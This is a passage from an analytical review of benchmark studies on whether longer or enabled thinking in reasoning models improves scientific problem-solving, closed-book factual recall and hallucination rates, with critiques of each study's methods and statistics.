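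ChemIQ leaves out most of what working chemists do, including judging which route to a compound is practical and working out why a reaction failed. A program generated every question, so the researchers can produce new ones that no model has seen in training. But a program can only set questions whose answers it can compute or check, and chemists already have software for much of that work. The spectra are simulated, and the reaction questions cover nine common reaction types with unambiguous products.

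Some of the difficulty also comes from the notation. When the researchers wrote the same molecules with their atoms in random order, o3-mini's accuracy on shortest paths fell by about 40%. A chemist looking at a drawing of the molecule would not have this problem. Runcie and colleagues infer that the models partly rely on shortcuts in the text instead of working out the whole structure.

ChemIQ is good evidence that longer thinking helps with careful, step-by-step work on molecular structures. It can't show that longer thinking helps less with recall, because it has no comparable set of recall-heavy questions. One result hints at a limit to the benefit. o3-mini numbered the positions on single rings correctly at least 80% of the time at every setting, but only about 20% of the time on two fused ring systems. The researchers suggest that the model may not have been familiar enough with the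 convention for numbering fused rings, which is more complicated, or that it may have misread the fused rings in the text.

### Ten science benchmarks at two settings

Li and colleagues ran six reasoning models at low and high effort on SciReas, the suite of 15,567 questions from which they drew their harder subset. The average gain ranged from 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.8 for o3-mini, at 3 to 12 times the cost per question. These are modest returns compared with ChemIQ. They also vary a lot by benchmark, as the scores of o3-mini and GPT-5 illustrate. (LAB-Bench and several others are selections from the original tests, and GPQA is the full set of 448 questions rather than Diamond.)

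| Benchmark | o3-mini, low → high | Log-odds gain | GPT-5, low → high | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 46.0% → 66.3% | 0.84 | 70.4% → 72.0% | 0.08 |
| SuperGPQA | 40.5% → 54.0% | 0.55 | 58.6% → 62.4% | 0.16 |
| GPQA | 63.4% → 73.9% | 0.49 | 79.2% → 82.4% | 0.21 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.5% → 51.1% | 0.47 | 60.0% → 64.9% | 0.21 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.1% → 85.0% | 0.21 | 86.5% → 88.6% | 0.19 |
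| LAB-Bench | 56.9% → 59.2% | 0.09 | 66.6% → 74.4% | 0.38 |
| SciEval | 83.8% → 83.4% | −0.03 | 87.4% → 86.1% | −0.11 |

o3-mini's gains from longer thinking fall in the order the claim predicts. Its score rose most on SciBench, a set of college-level problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and hardly changed on LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology. For GPT-5, the order of the gains is nearly reversed.

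I wouldn't read much into either extreme. SciBench seems to have a ceiling near 72%, since all six models scored between 66% and 72% at high effort, and GPT-5 nearly reached that ceiling at low effort. The LAB-Bench score is an average over three tasks, one of which, on cloning, has only 33 questions. Each of those questions is worth a full point of the average, so eight more right answers on that task would produce GPT-5's entire gain.

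Li and colleagues also found that higher effort brought larger gains on questions that contain mathematics than on those that don't. They classified a question as mathematical if it contained a free-standing number, so a medical question could be misclassified because it gave a patient's age. Such mistakes probably make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

A more serious problem with using this result as evidence about recall is that Li and colleagues built SciReas without the parts of the original benchmarks that mostly ask for facts, such as the basic-knowledge section of SciEval. Most of the questions without mathematics therefore still need reasoning. The comparison shows only that longer thinking helps more with calculation than with other kinds of scientific reasoning.

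### Selecting the questions that thinking rescued

GPT-5's scores at low and high effort differed by 3.0 points on the full benchmark and by 12.2 points on SciReas-Pro, the subset of 1,260 questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was 0.35 points on the full benchmark and 2.3 on the subset.

The subset consists of questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with less thinking and right with more, so these two models are guaranteed to show a large gap on it. Some of that gap is luck. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at either setting, it has a 25% chance of getting it wrong with less thinking and right with more, even though longer thinking doesn't help with that question.

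GPT-5 wasn't used to select the questions, so its own lucky answers can't explain its wider gap. The result shows that when longer thinking helps one model with a question, it tends to help other models with it too. Li and colleagues found the same using a different model to select questions. They kept the 3,208 that the open model Qwen3-32B answered correctly with thinking on and incorrectly with it off. On these questions, Claude Sonnet 4's gap widened from 1.8 to 7.2 points and o3's from 2.2 to 4.4.

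The wider gap still can't show whether thinking helped with recall or with reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute the failures overwhelmingly to reasoning, but the human part of that evidence is the researchers' own reading of 80 cases, with the wrong short answer next to the right long one. A short answer that omits a crucial fact can easily look like hasty reasoning. (They used separate experiments, with facts supplied in the prompt, to study recall.)

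The make-up of the subset is more revealing than the gap. By the free-standing-number rule, 1,172 of its 1,260 questions (93%) contain mathematics, compared with 64% of the SciReas questions that Li and colleagues classified. The subset therefore includes about 14% of the mathematical questions and about 2% of the others. Models may already have answered more of the non-mathematical questions at low effort, leaving fewer for longer thinking to correct. Even so, a sevenfold difference is hard to explain unless longer thinking helps calculation more.

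### Many attempts at GPQA

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA and 96.5% on its physics questions when it made parallel attempts. The experiment used computation equivalent to 256 independent samples, a learned scoring model to choose among the answers, and up to 64,000 thinking tokens.

These percentages match 168 correct answers on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 83 on its 86 physics questions. That leaves 85 correct answers on the 112 chemistry and biology questions, or 76%. Physics was still about 20 points ahead after a very large amount of parallel computation. This gap is in final scores, and physics may have gained no more from the computation than the other subjects did.

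A majority vote over many attempts usually selects the answer the model is most likely to give. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 20% of the time, a vote over 256 attempts is almost certain to be right. If it picks the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 40% of the time, the vote will nearly always be wrong. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors but not a false answer that the model gives consistently.

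Anthropic improved scores more with the scoring model than with majority vote. That result is harder to interpret, though, because the scorer is a second trained model that may contribute knowledge of its own, even though the answering model's weights stayed fixed. Anthropic had not made this method available in the released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so users would have seen lower scores.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

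The largest same-model study is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. Each model could keep working until it reached a token limit, which ranged from 5 million to 30 million depending on the benchmark. When its context grew too long, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier material.

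A model could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, the feedback after each submission showed whether the answer was correct (or, on one benchmark, the answer's score). In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A second model ended the attempt if three submissions in a row meant the same thing. Every model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

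McFadyen and colleagues compared the final scores with the scores at the budgets that evaluators usually allow:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
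| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and HealthBench of conversations about health, which a model grades against physicians' scoring guides. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test command-line work and software engineering. The small gains on those two are unsurprising, because their usual budgets were already close to the new ones. HealthBench's score barely moved even though its budget grew 625-fold, compared with 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam and tenfold for FrontierMath.

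The margins are one reason to be cautious about concluding that the mathematics needed reasoning and the medicine needed knowledge. If they are standard deviations across the six models, the average gain on Humanity's Last Exam has a standard error of about 4 points, so the average is fairly reliable but individual models differ greatly. If they are confidence intervals, the gains on that test and on FrontierMath are barely distinguishable from zero. The study also used only 12 FrontierMath tasks, so an 11.7-point gain amounts to less than one and a half tasks. Some of FrontierMath's public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

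The scoring rule matters even more, because an attempt counted as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. More tokens therefore allowed more guesses as well as more thought. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first submissions were right about a quarter of the time. Crediting any correct submission raised this to about a third without feedback and about half with it. Reaching 90% of that improvement took 12 or 13 submissions, and McFadyen and colleagues describe the process as largely a series of short answer attempts.

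That sounds more like someone trying one half-remembered name after another than like a long derivation. Random guessing would seldom have worked, because the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions and kept only the free-response ones. But a model that had the right fact among a dozen candidates would benefit greatly from this rule. Some of the 12-point gain could therefore come from recall, and the study does not separate the exam's mathematics from its other subjects.

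Telling models whether each answer is right inflates the gain further. When the token budget rose from its usual level to 5 million, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. The smaller gain is closer to what a person without an answer key could get, but it is still too high, because that person would also have to choose among the submissions. When McFadyen and colleagues credited only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, using a model to choose the submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

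HealthBench results did improve with other ways of using computation. A reply counted as a success if it beat the median score. Repeated submission raised the success rate by 14 points, nearly all within the first three tries. Those tries probably fit within the usual 16,000 tokens, which would explain why a larger budget added almost nothing. Splitting the full budget among ten separate attempts and crediting the best one raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the same split raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%.

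The HealthBench result is therefore not good evidence that medical questions depend on knowledge that thinking can't improve. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that limited knowledge may explain the flat curve, but also that the grading model may have stopped detecting improvements or that their set-up may have suited the task badly. I find the pattern across attempts more informative. It suggests that the models could often produce a better reply, but that working longer on a single attempt was a poor way to reach it.

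The study also capped each stretch of thinking at 16,000 tokens. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Scores 3% on the Hardest Test Humans Could Write* (2026), accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens up to about that length, then falls. If the models chose how long to think, accuracy may fall partly because they think longest about the hardest questions. The gains at millions of tokens came from many rounds of work and many submissions, so they don't show what a single uninterrupted stretch of thinking that long would do.

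### When the error is in what the model sees

Nearly all of these tests use text alone. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) also includes images. Its 544 prompts are easy for people. In one, the model sees several mugs of coffee and must count those in front that have no steam. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Across 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

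The 73% partly reflects how Kelly and colleagues built the test. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it, which excluded text questions that all five could answer. The smaller benefit from reasoning is the more useful finding. If a model has misread the colour of a letter, thinking longer may only lead it to reason more carefully from the wrong colour, unless it corrects its reading of the image.

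Scientists read gels, spectra and diagrams all the time, and medallists identified misread figures among the failures in *ScienceArena*. Li and colleagues removed questions with images from the LAB-Bench and OlympiadBench portions of SciReas, and ChemIQ gives its spectra as lists of numbers. The gains on those tests are in working with information already given as text or numbers, and they could be considerably smaller for a model that has to read the spectrum itself.

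## Fact tests without search when the model thinks more

A closed-book question about a single fact requires no calculation, so if thinking helped only with steps that build on each other, it shouldn't change the score. Published results seem to conflict. In some experiments, longer thinking leaves accuracy flat and produces more false answers. In others, thinking recovers a large share of the facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce when it answers immediately. These results mostly agree once we distinguish between turning thinking on and making it longer.

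### Extending the thinking

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested 14 reasoning models on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric (facts that ordinary users look up) and all 824 from FRAMES. FRAMES questions chain several facts together, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. To lengthen the thinking, the researchers raised the effort setting on some models and the token budget on others. For the Qwen3 models and some small models distilled from R1 (trained on its output), they added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

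More thinking hardly changed most models' accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low, with almost the same accuracy on all three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The main exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At 256 tokens, these models often reached the limit before they finished thinking, so their gain is probably more like the effect of turning thinking on than the effect of extending it.

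The hallucination ratio changed much more. On SimpleQA it rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Most of the new errors were on questions the models had previously declined (95% for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA). The ratio fell for a few models. Grok-3 mini's fell by 4.4 points, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped giving a wrong answer, it said "I don't know" instead of giving the right one. Longer thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer.

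A model can become more confident in a wrong answer as it thinks longer. In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, a society for AI research (the correct answer is 1993). At low effort, it considered several years and declined to answer. At high effort, it settled on 2005, wrote that it remembered seeing his name on that year's list, and repeated this until it was "fairly sure".

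Zhao, Hooi and Ng call this confirmation bias. They also report that the wrong final answer first appeared 17% of the way through the chain of thought at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But these percentages are relative to length, and gpt-oss-20b's thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort. The wrong answer therefore probably appeared later, after about three times as many tokens, and the model still had far more time afterwards to invent support for it.

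Parallel attempts instead made the models less willing to answer. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote over 15 attempts, the hallucination ratio fell for all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 points for a small model distilled from R1. In most of the cases that improved, "I don't know" had won the vote. Accuracy again stayed roughly level, except for a 4-point gain by Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA.

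### Facts that a fixed model cannot supply

Zhao, Hooi and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation. It concerns what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other knowledge, such as a stranger's birthday. In their model, a question has m possible answers, all equally likely in advance, and the answers to different questions are independent. Knowing a thousand other birthdays is no help with this one. The argument then runs as follows:

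1. Training produces a model, M, that may contain some information about the correct answer, A. The mutual information I(A; M) is the average number of bits by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero if the training data contained nothing about the fact.
2. At test time, a procedure can query the model many times, and each query can depend on earlier replies. The result is a transcript, T, from which the procedure produces a final response, R. This covers long chains of thought, parallel attempts and any mixture of the two, but not search.
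3. The correct answer can influence the transcript only through the model, and the response only through the transcript. The dependence therefore runs A → M → T → R.
4. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no step in such a chain can add information about A. Hence I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M).
5. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, converts this into a limit on accuracy: the probability of a right answer is at most (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m, with information measured in bits.

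With 365 possible birthdays, log₂ m is about 8.5. If the model has no information about a birthday, the limit on its accuracy is 1/8.5, or about 12%. This limit is loose, since a blind guess is right only 0.3% of the time. If training instead has a 35% chance of storing a birthday exactly and otherwise stores nothing about it, the model holds about 3 bits per birthday on average, and its accuracy can't exceed 47% however long it thinks.

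The limit on accuracy also implies a minimum number of errors. If a model attempts 80% of such questions and can get at most 12% right, it must get at least 68% wrong. So if a model thinks longer and attempts more questions without gaining any information, it will hallucinate more. The researchers observed that longer thinking made models attempt more questions, but the theorem doesn't predict this.

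The bound limits accuracy only on facts about which the weights hold little or no information. When a model has stored a fact, I(A; M) is close to log₂ m and the limit is around 100%, so thinking could still raise accuracy a lot. Zhao, Hooi and Ng accept this, and distinguish questions limited by information from questions limited by computation. Their example is GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved the hallucination ratio. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination ratio by over 10 points.

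The same limit applies to a model that answers at once, so the theorem alone can't explain why low and high effort give similar scores. It would explain this only if low effort already extracted nearly everything in the weights, which has to be tested. The theorem also doesn't cover facts that a model can infer from others. For example, a chemist can often tell from a compound's structure whether it dissolves in water, without ever having looked it up.

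### Turning thinking on

An appendix to the same study compares six models' scores with thinking off and with a small amount of thinking. For the GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal effort setting. The shares of attempted questions and the log-odds gains below are calculated from those scores.

| Model | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, right among attempted | SimpleQA, log-odds gain | FRAMES, accuracy | FRAMES, log-odds gain |
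|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 45% → 74% | 1.03 | 14.6% → 64.9% | 2.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 15% → 35% | 0.47 | 22.0% → 47.1% | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 30% → 32% | 0.69 | 16.9% → 32.8% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 38% → 36% | 0.16 | 50.4% → 52.8% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 5% → 10% | −0.15 | 8.3% → 17.0% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 8% → 9% | −0.17 | 8.6% → 18.3% | 0.87 |

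Turning on thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, with an average of only 477 thinking tokens. Its F-score, which combines overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions, rose from 28% to 53%. When GPT-5 used ten times as many tokens, its F-score stayed around 52%. These results cover only one model on one test.

The size of the first gain varies a lot, and part of it comes from models attempting more questions. GPT-5 attempted more questions and also got a much larger share of its attempts right. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 71% of the questions instead of 42%, but the share of its attempts that were right barely changed. It may have recalled more facts, since the questions it had declined were probably harder, or it may only have guessed more. Claude Sonnet 4's gain on SimpleQA is within the sampling error for 800 questions. The Qwen models got no more facts right with thinking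 on, but they made fewer errors because they declined more often.

Five of the six models gained more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA, even when gains are measured in log-odds. This supports the weak form of the claim, that thinking helps more when a question needs several steps. GPT-5's gain on FRAMES is somewhat inflated because the model declined to answer 75% of those questions at the minimal thinking setting.

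Gekhman and colleagues looked for the same difference within one test and didn't find it. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with labels for those that need reasoning or several steps. Turning thinking on didn't help the questions with either label more than the rest. But 903 of the 1,000 questions are single-hop, meaning they ask for one fact directly, so the complex group is small and its confidence intervals are wide. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval includes no benefit. The result is too imprecise to show that the gains are equal. FRAMES has far more questions that chain facts, but it differs from SimpleQA in more than the number of steps.

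Gekhman and colleagues' stronger result is that thinking raised pass@k for every model and question set they tested. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with thinking off and on. The questions were SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fill simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?". The gap between thinking on and off often widened as k grew, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled pass@k.

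The two curves did not converge, so thinking must also have brought up answers that were very unlikely without it. If it had only made fairly likely answers likelier, 100 attempts without thinking would have found most of the same answers. The very unlikely answers may still have been possible without thinking, since an answer with a 0.1% chance on each attempt has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts. Lucky guesses also raise pass@100, particularly when the answer is a year, so a model that merely varied its guesses more would score higher.

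Thinking also turns some right answers wrong, which an average gain doesn't show. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without thinking on each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. For Qwen3-8B, thinking changed 11.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. When a right answer became wrong, the chain of thought often contained phrases of doubt such as "But wait". The pattern was similar for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Some answers would change between any two runs of the same model, so thinking probably corrects and spoils fewer answers than these percentages suggest. This affects the net gain of 4.2 points less.

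Turning thinking off may not stop a model from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that in tests on six models, answers often still contained visible reasoning with thinking off, more often for open-ended questions than for yes-or-no ones. When this happens, comparing scores with thinking on and off compares long reasoning with short reasoning, which understates what thinking contributes. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4 gained so little from thinking. With thinking off, it got 50% of FRAMES right, while no other model exceeded 22%.

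### Stored facts that models fail to produce

None of these comparisons show whether a model had stored the facts it got wrong. Calderon and colleagues measured this directly for 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to each question. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could either continue the source passage or answer a question placed after it. They counted it as recalled if the model passed all four questions, two in each direction, without the passage.

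| Model | Encoded | Recalled at once | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Thinking recovered more than half of these failures. Across the models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without thinking, compared with roughly 5% to 15% of the facts it had not stored (nearer 20% for some models). This contrast is the best evidence that thinking retrieves stored facts rather than working out new ones. However, the group of facts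 not stored is small for the best models, with only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Willingness to answer can't account for much of this gain. The grade for each question uses only responses that are clearly right or wrong, and fewer than 5% were anything else. Greater variety in the guesses is also an unlikely explanation, because the models trained to think became more consistently right across their eight responses. The Gemma models, which have no such training and thought only because of an instruction in the prompt, were more likely to produce at least one right answer but less likely to be right every time. Thinking may therefore help recall reliably only after suitable training. (Training can also improve recall without thinking: *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes stored facts that a model rarely produces reliably recallable.)

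The definitions make the gap between encoding and recall look larger than it would on ordinary questions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests that include a helpful passage, but as recalled only if it passes all four tests given without a passage. By this standard, GPT-5 fails to immediately recall 35% of its encoded facts. If only the two questions in the original direction count, it fails on 17%, which is about half as large a gap but still substantial.

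Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro often fails to recall facts it has encoded, especially rare ones. It had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth, but without thinking it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. In log-odds, however, the gain was larger for popular facts (about 1.4, compared with 1.1 for rare ones), so which kind thinking helps more depends on the measure.

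Models also recognise answers they can't produce. They recalled fewer facts when a question reversed the order in the source text. In multiple-choice form, however, the reversed questions were no harder, and were easier for nine of the 13 models. Tests like MMLU and GPQA, which list the right answer among the options, will therefore miss many recall failures and leave less room for thinking to improve recall.

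A different method leads to a similar conclusion. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. The first token is also a clue, since the start of a surname rules out most other names. But the models continued a correct start more confidently than a wrong start of the same type that had been equally likely beforehand. The models could also correct most of the errors that the cue corrected by reasoning instead. Thinking may help partly by letting a model delay its choice of the answer's first token.

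### How thinking helps when there is nothing to work out

Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that extra tokens help regardless of their content. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use results from earlier ones, so even meaningless text lets it do more computation before it answers. To test this, the researchers replaced each chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

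With filler that repeated "Let me think.", accuracy rose from 0.206 with thinking off to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. Real chains of thought scored about 0.28 and 0.57 on nearly the same questions, so filler produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Filler fell further short of real chains of thought when the model had more attempts. A single "Let me think." did worse than the repeated version, which rules out thinking mode alone as the reason for the gain.

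On SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose as filler was added until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily up to 16,384. Extra computation therefore helps recall only up to a point, even when the filler contains no false claims that could mislead the model.

The second explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts from each chain of thought, removed those that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking off. With these facts, the model recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did considerably better than with filler of the same length. The facts still helped more than filler when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, so leaked answers can't explain the whole effect.

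In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. When Gekhman and colleagues supplied the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth, the model answered correctly even with thinking off. They treat this as retrieval helped by related facts, but going through a list to find the tenth entry is also a short procedure in which each step depends on the last, so the line between recall and reasoning is blurred here. The passage in Calderon and colleagues' encoding test probably works in a similar way, except that the researchers supply the related facts.

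A model can also recall related facts that are false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check the facts in 100 of its own chains of thought per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. To correct for that, the researchers compared chains of thought for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on one test and 0.86 on the other, and they take a slope below 1 as a sign of harm. But some questions had only ten chains in a group, so their success rates are noisy, and noise in the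 horizontal variable flattens a fitted line even if false facts do no harm. The true effect could therefore be smaller than the slopes suggest. False facts could well mislead the model, as the Mylopoulos example suggests, but this comparison doesn't establish how often they do.

Choosing only chains of thought with correct facts would raise expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But a model can't easily make that choice without search, which someone could use to look up the answer directly.

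### Why further thinking adds little

The experiments are reasonably consistent with each other if thinking retrieves most of the facts it can within the first few hundred or few thousand tokens. Over those tokens, the extra computation and the related facts the model recalls help it find answers it would have missed. Further text mostly gives it more chances to guess and to become more confident in its guesses. The filler experiment also suggests that very long inputs make recall worse.

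Neither reasoning training nor longer thinking can supply facts that a model never stored. Qwen3-8B gained 4.2 points on TriviaQA but nothing on SimpleQA, whose questions are more obscure. A model of that size has probably stored few of SimpleQA's answers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng also suggest that the Qwen models lacked the information.

For larger models, missing information is a less convincing explanation of the plateau. GPT-5 still failed to recall 12% of the Wikipedia facts with thinking on, although its weights held them. The information bound doesn't rule out recovering those facts, so if longer thinking doesn't recover them, the problem must be how the model searches its memory. Calderon and colleagues used only the default thinking setting, and Zhao, Hooi and Ng varied the length of thinking without measuring whether the models had encoded the facts. Running the Wikipedia questions at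 several effort levels would show whether longer thinking recovers any more of the stored facts.

The rise in hallucinations doesn't mean that better reasoning makes models less factual in general. Turning thinking on lowered the hallucination ratio on SimpleQA for four of the six models in the appendix. Extending thinking raised the ratio mainly by making models less cautious. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* and found no comparison that established, under matched conditions, that an intervention improved reasoning while lowering factual reliability.

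### From Wikipedia to specialist science

Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One of the facts is the name of the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. The researchers caution that their results may not generalise to other sources. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, and other websites repeat much of its content. But a specialist fact, such as the temperature at which a particular enzyme stops working, may appear in only one or two papers.

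Models have therefore probably stored a smaller share of specialist facts, so thinking can recover fewer of them. GPT-5 gained 21.5 points on the Wikipedia facts because it had stored 95% of them, failed to recall about 35% of those without thinking, and recovered 64% of the failures by thinking. If it had stored only half the facts in some specialist field, the same rates would give a gain of about 11 points. But rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. If the model failed to recall half of its stored facts in that field without thinking, and recovered 60% of the failures by thinking, the gain would be 15 points. The 11-point and 15-point gains are only illustrations, but they show that thinking could still help a model recall many more facts in a field it knows only partly.

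Scientific facts also tend to be less arbitrary than a person's birthday or the name of a band's bassist. Knowledge of related enzymes narrows the range of plausible temperatures for an enzyme, so a model may reach a fair estimate of a value it never stored. The information bound for arbitrary facts doesn't rule this out, and the estimate would look like better recall on a fact test. Thinking could therefore raise scores on specialist facts by more than it improves retrieval.

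Researchers could use the same method to measure encoding and recall in specialist fields. Calderon and colleagues built their questions with an automated pipeline that they expect to work on other collections of text, and testing a frontier model on the full set costs about $500. A set built from journal articles instead of Wikipedia would show how many specialist facts a model has stored and how many it recalls only with thinking. It wouldn't show whether the model recalls a fact needed partway through a science problem, because every question asks for the fact directly.

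## Training experiments on what reinforcement learning does to recall

Reasoning training has raised scores less on fact tests than on problems. One explanation is that thinking can't help recall much. Another is that developers mostly rewarded mathematics, code and science problems, so models got little practice at recalling facts. If the second explanation is right, recall should improve considerably once training rewards it. Two experiments from 2026 tested this, one with thinking and one without.

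### Rewarding recall with thinking on

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, first measured how much existing reasoning models gain from thinking on closed-book trivia. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Forcing three open models to leave the chain of thought empty lowered their scores by 6.9 points on average. gpt-oss-20b lost 15 points on TriviaQA and 6 on Natural Questions, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, its score fell from 80.9% to 25.9%. In log-odds, thinking raised this model's score by about 0.6 on TriviaQA and 2.5 on MATH, so it helped recall far less than it helped mathematics.

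Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by a further 0.8 points on average across four models, but slightly lowered three of the models' scores on MATH. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models do their best reasoning automatically in mathematics but not in recall. This contrast does not hold for the strongest model, GPT-5.2, which gained 1.2 points on MATH from the same prompt and about 1 point on the trivia tests.

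They then trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The reward was 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly, 0.5 for a longer answer that contained it, and 0 for anything else, with a small penalty for the wrong format. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on its own chains of thought that had led to correct answers.

| Test | Before | Imitating its own correct chains | Reinforcement learning |
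|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| StrategyQA | 71.5% | 72.5% | 74.5% |

Of these tests, only TriviaQA was used in training. The gains from reinforcement learning shown here are statistically significant on every test except SimpleQA. On the first four tests, a second model extracted the answer from each response before scoring. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA gain is 27.1 points instead of 9.9, but much of the larger gain comes from learning to answer in the expected form. Some of the 9.9 points could come from facts the model learned during training, because Ma and Hewitt don't report removing test questions that ask for the same fact as a training question.

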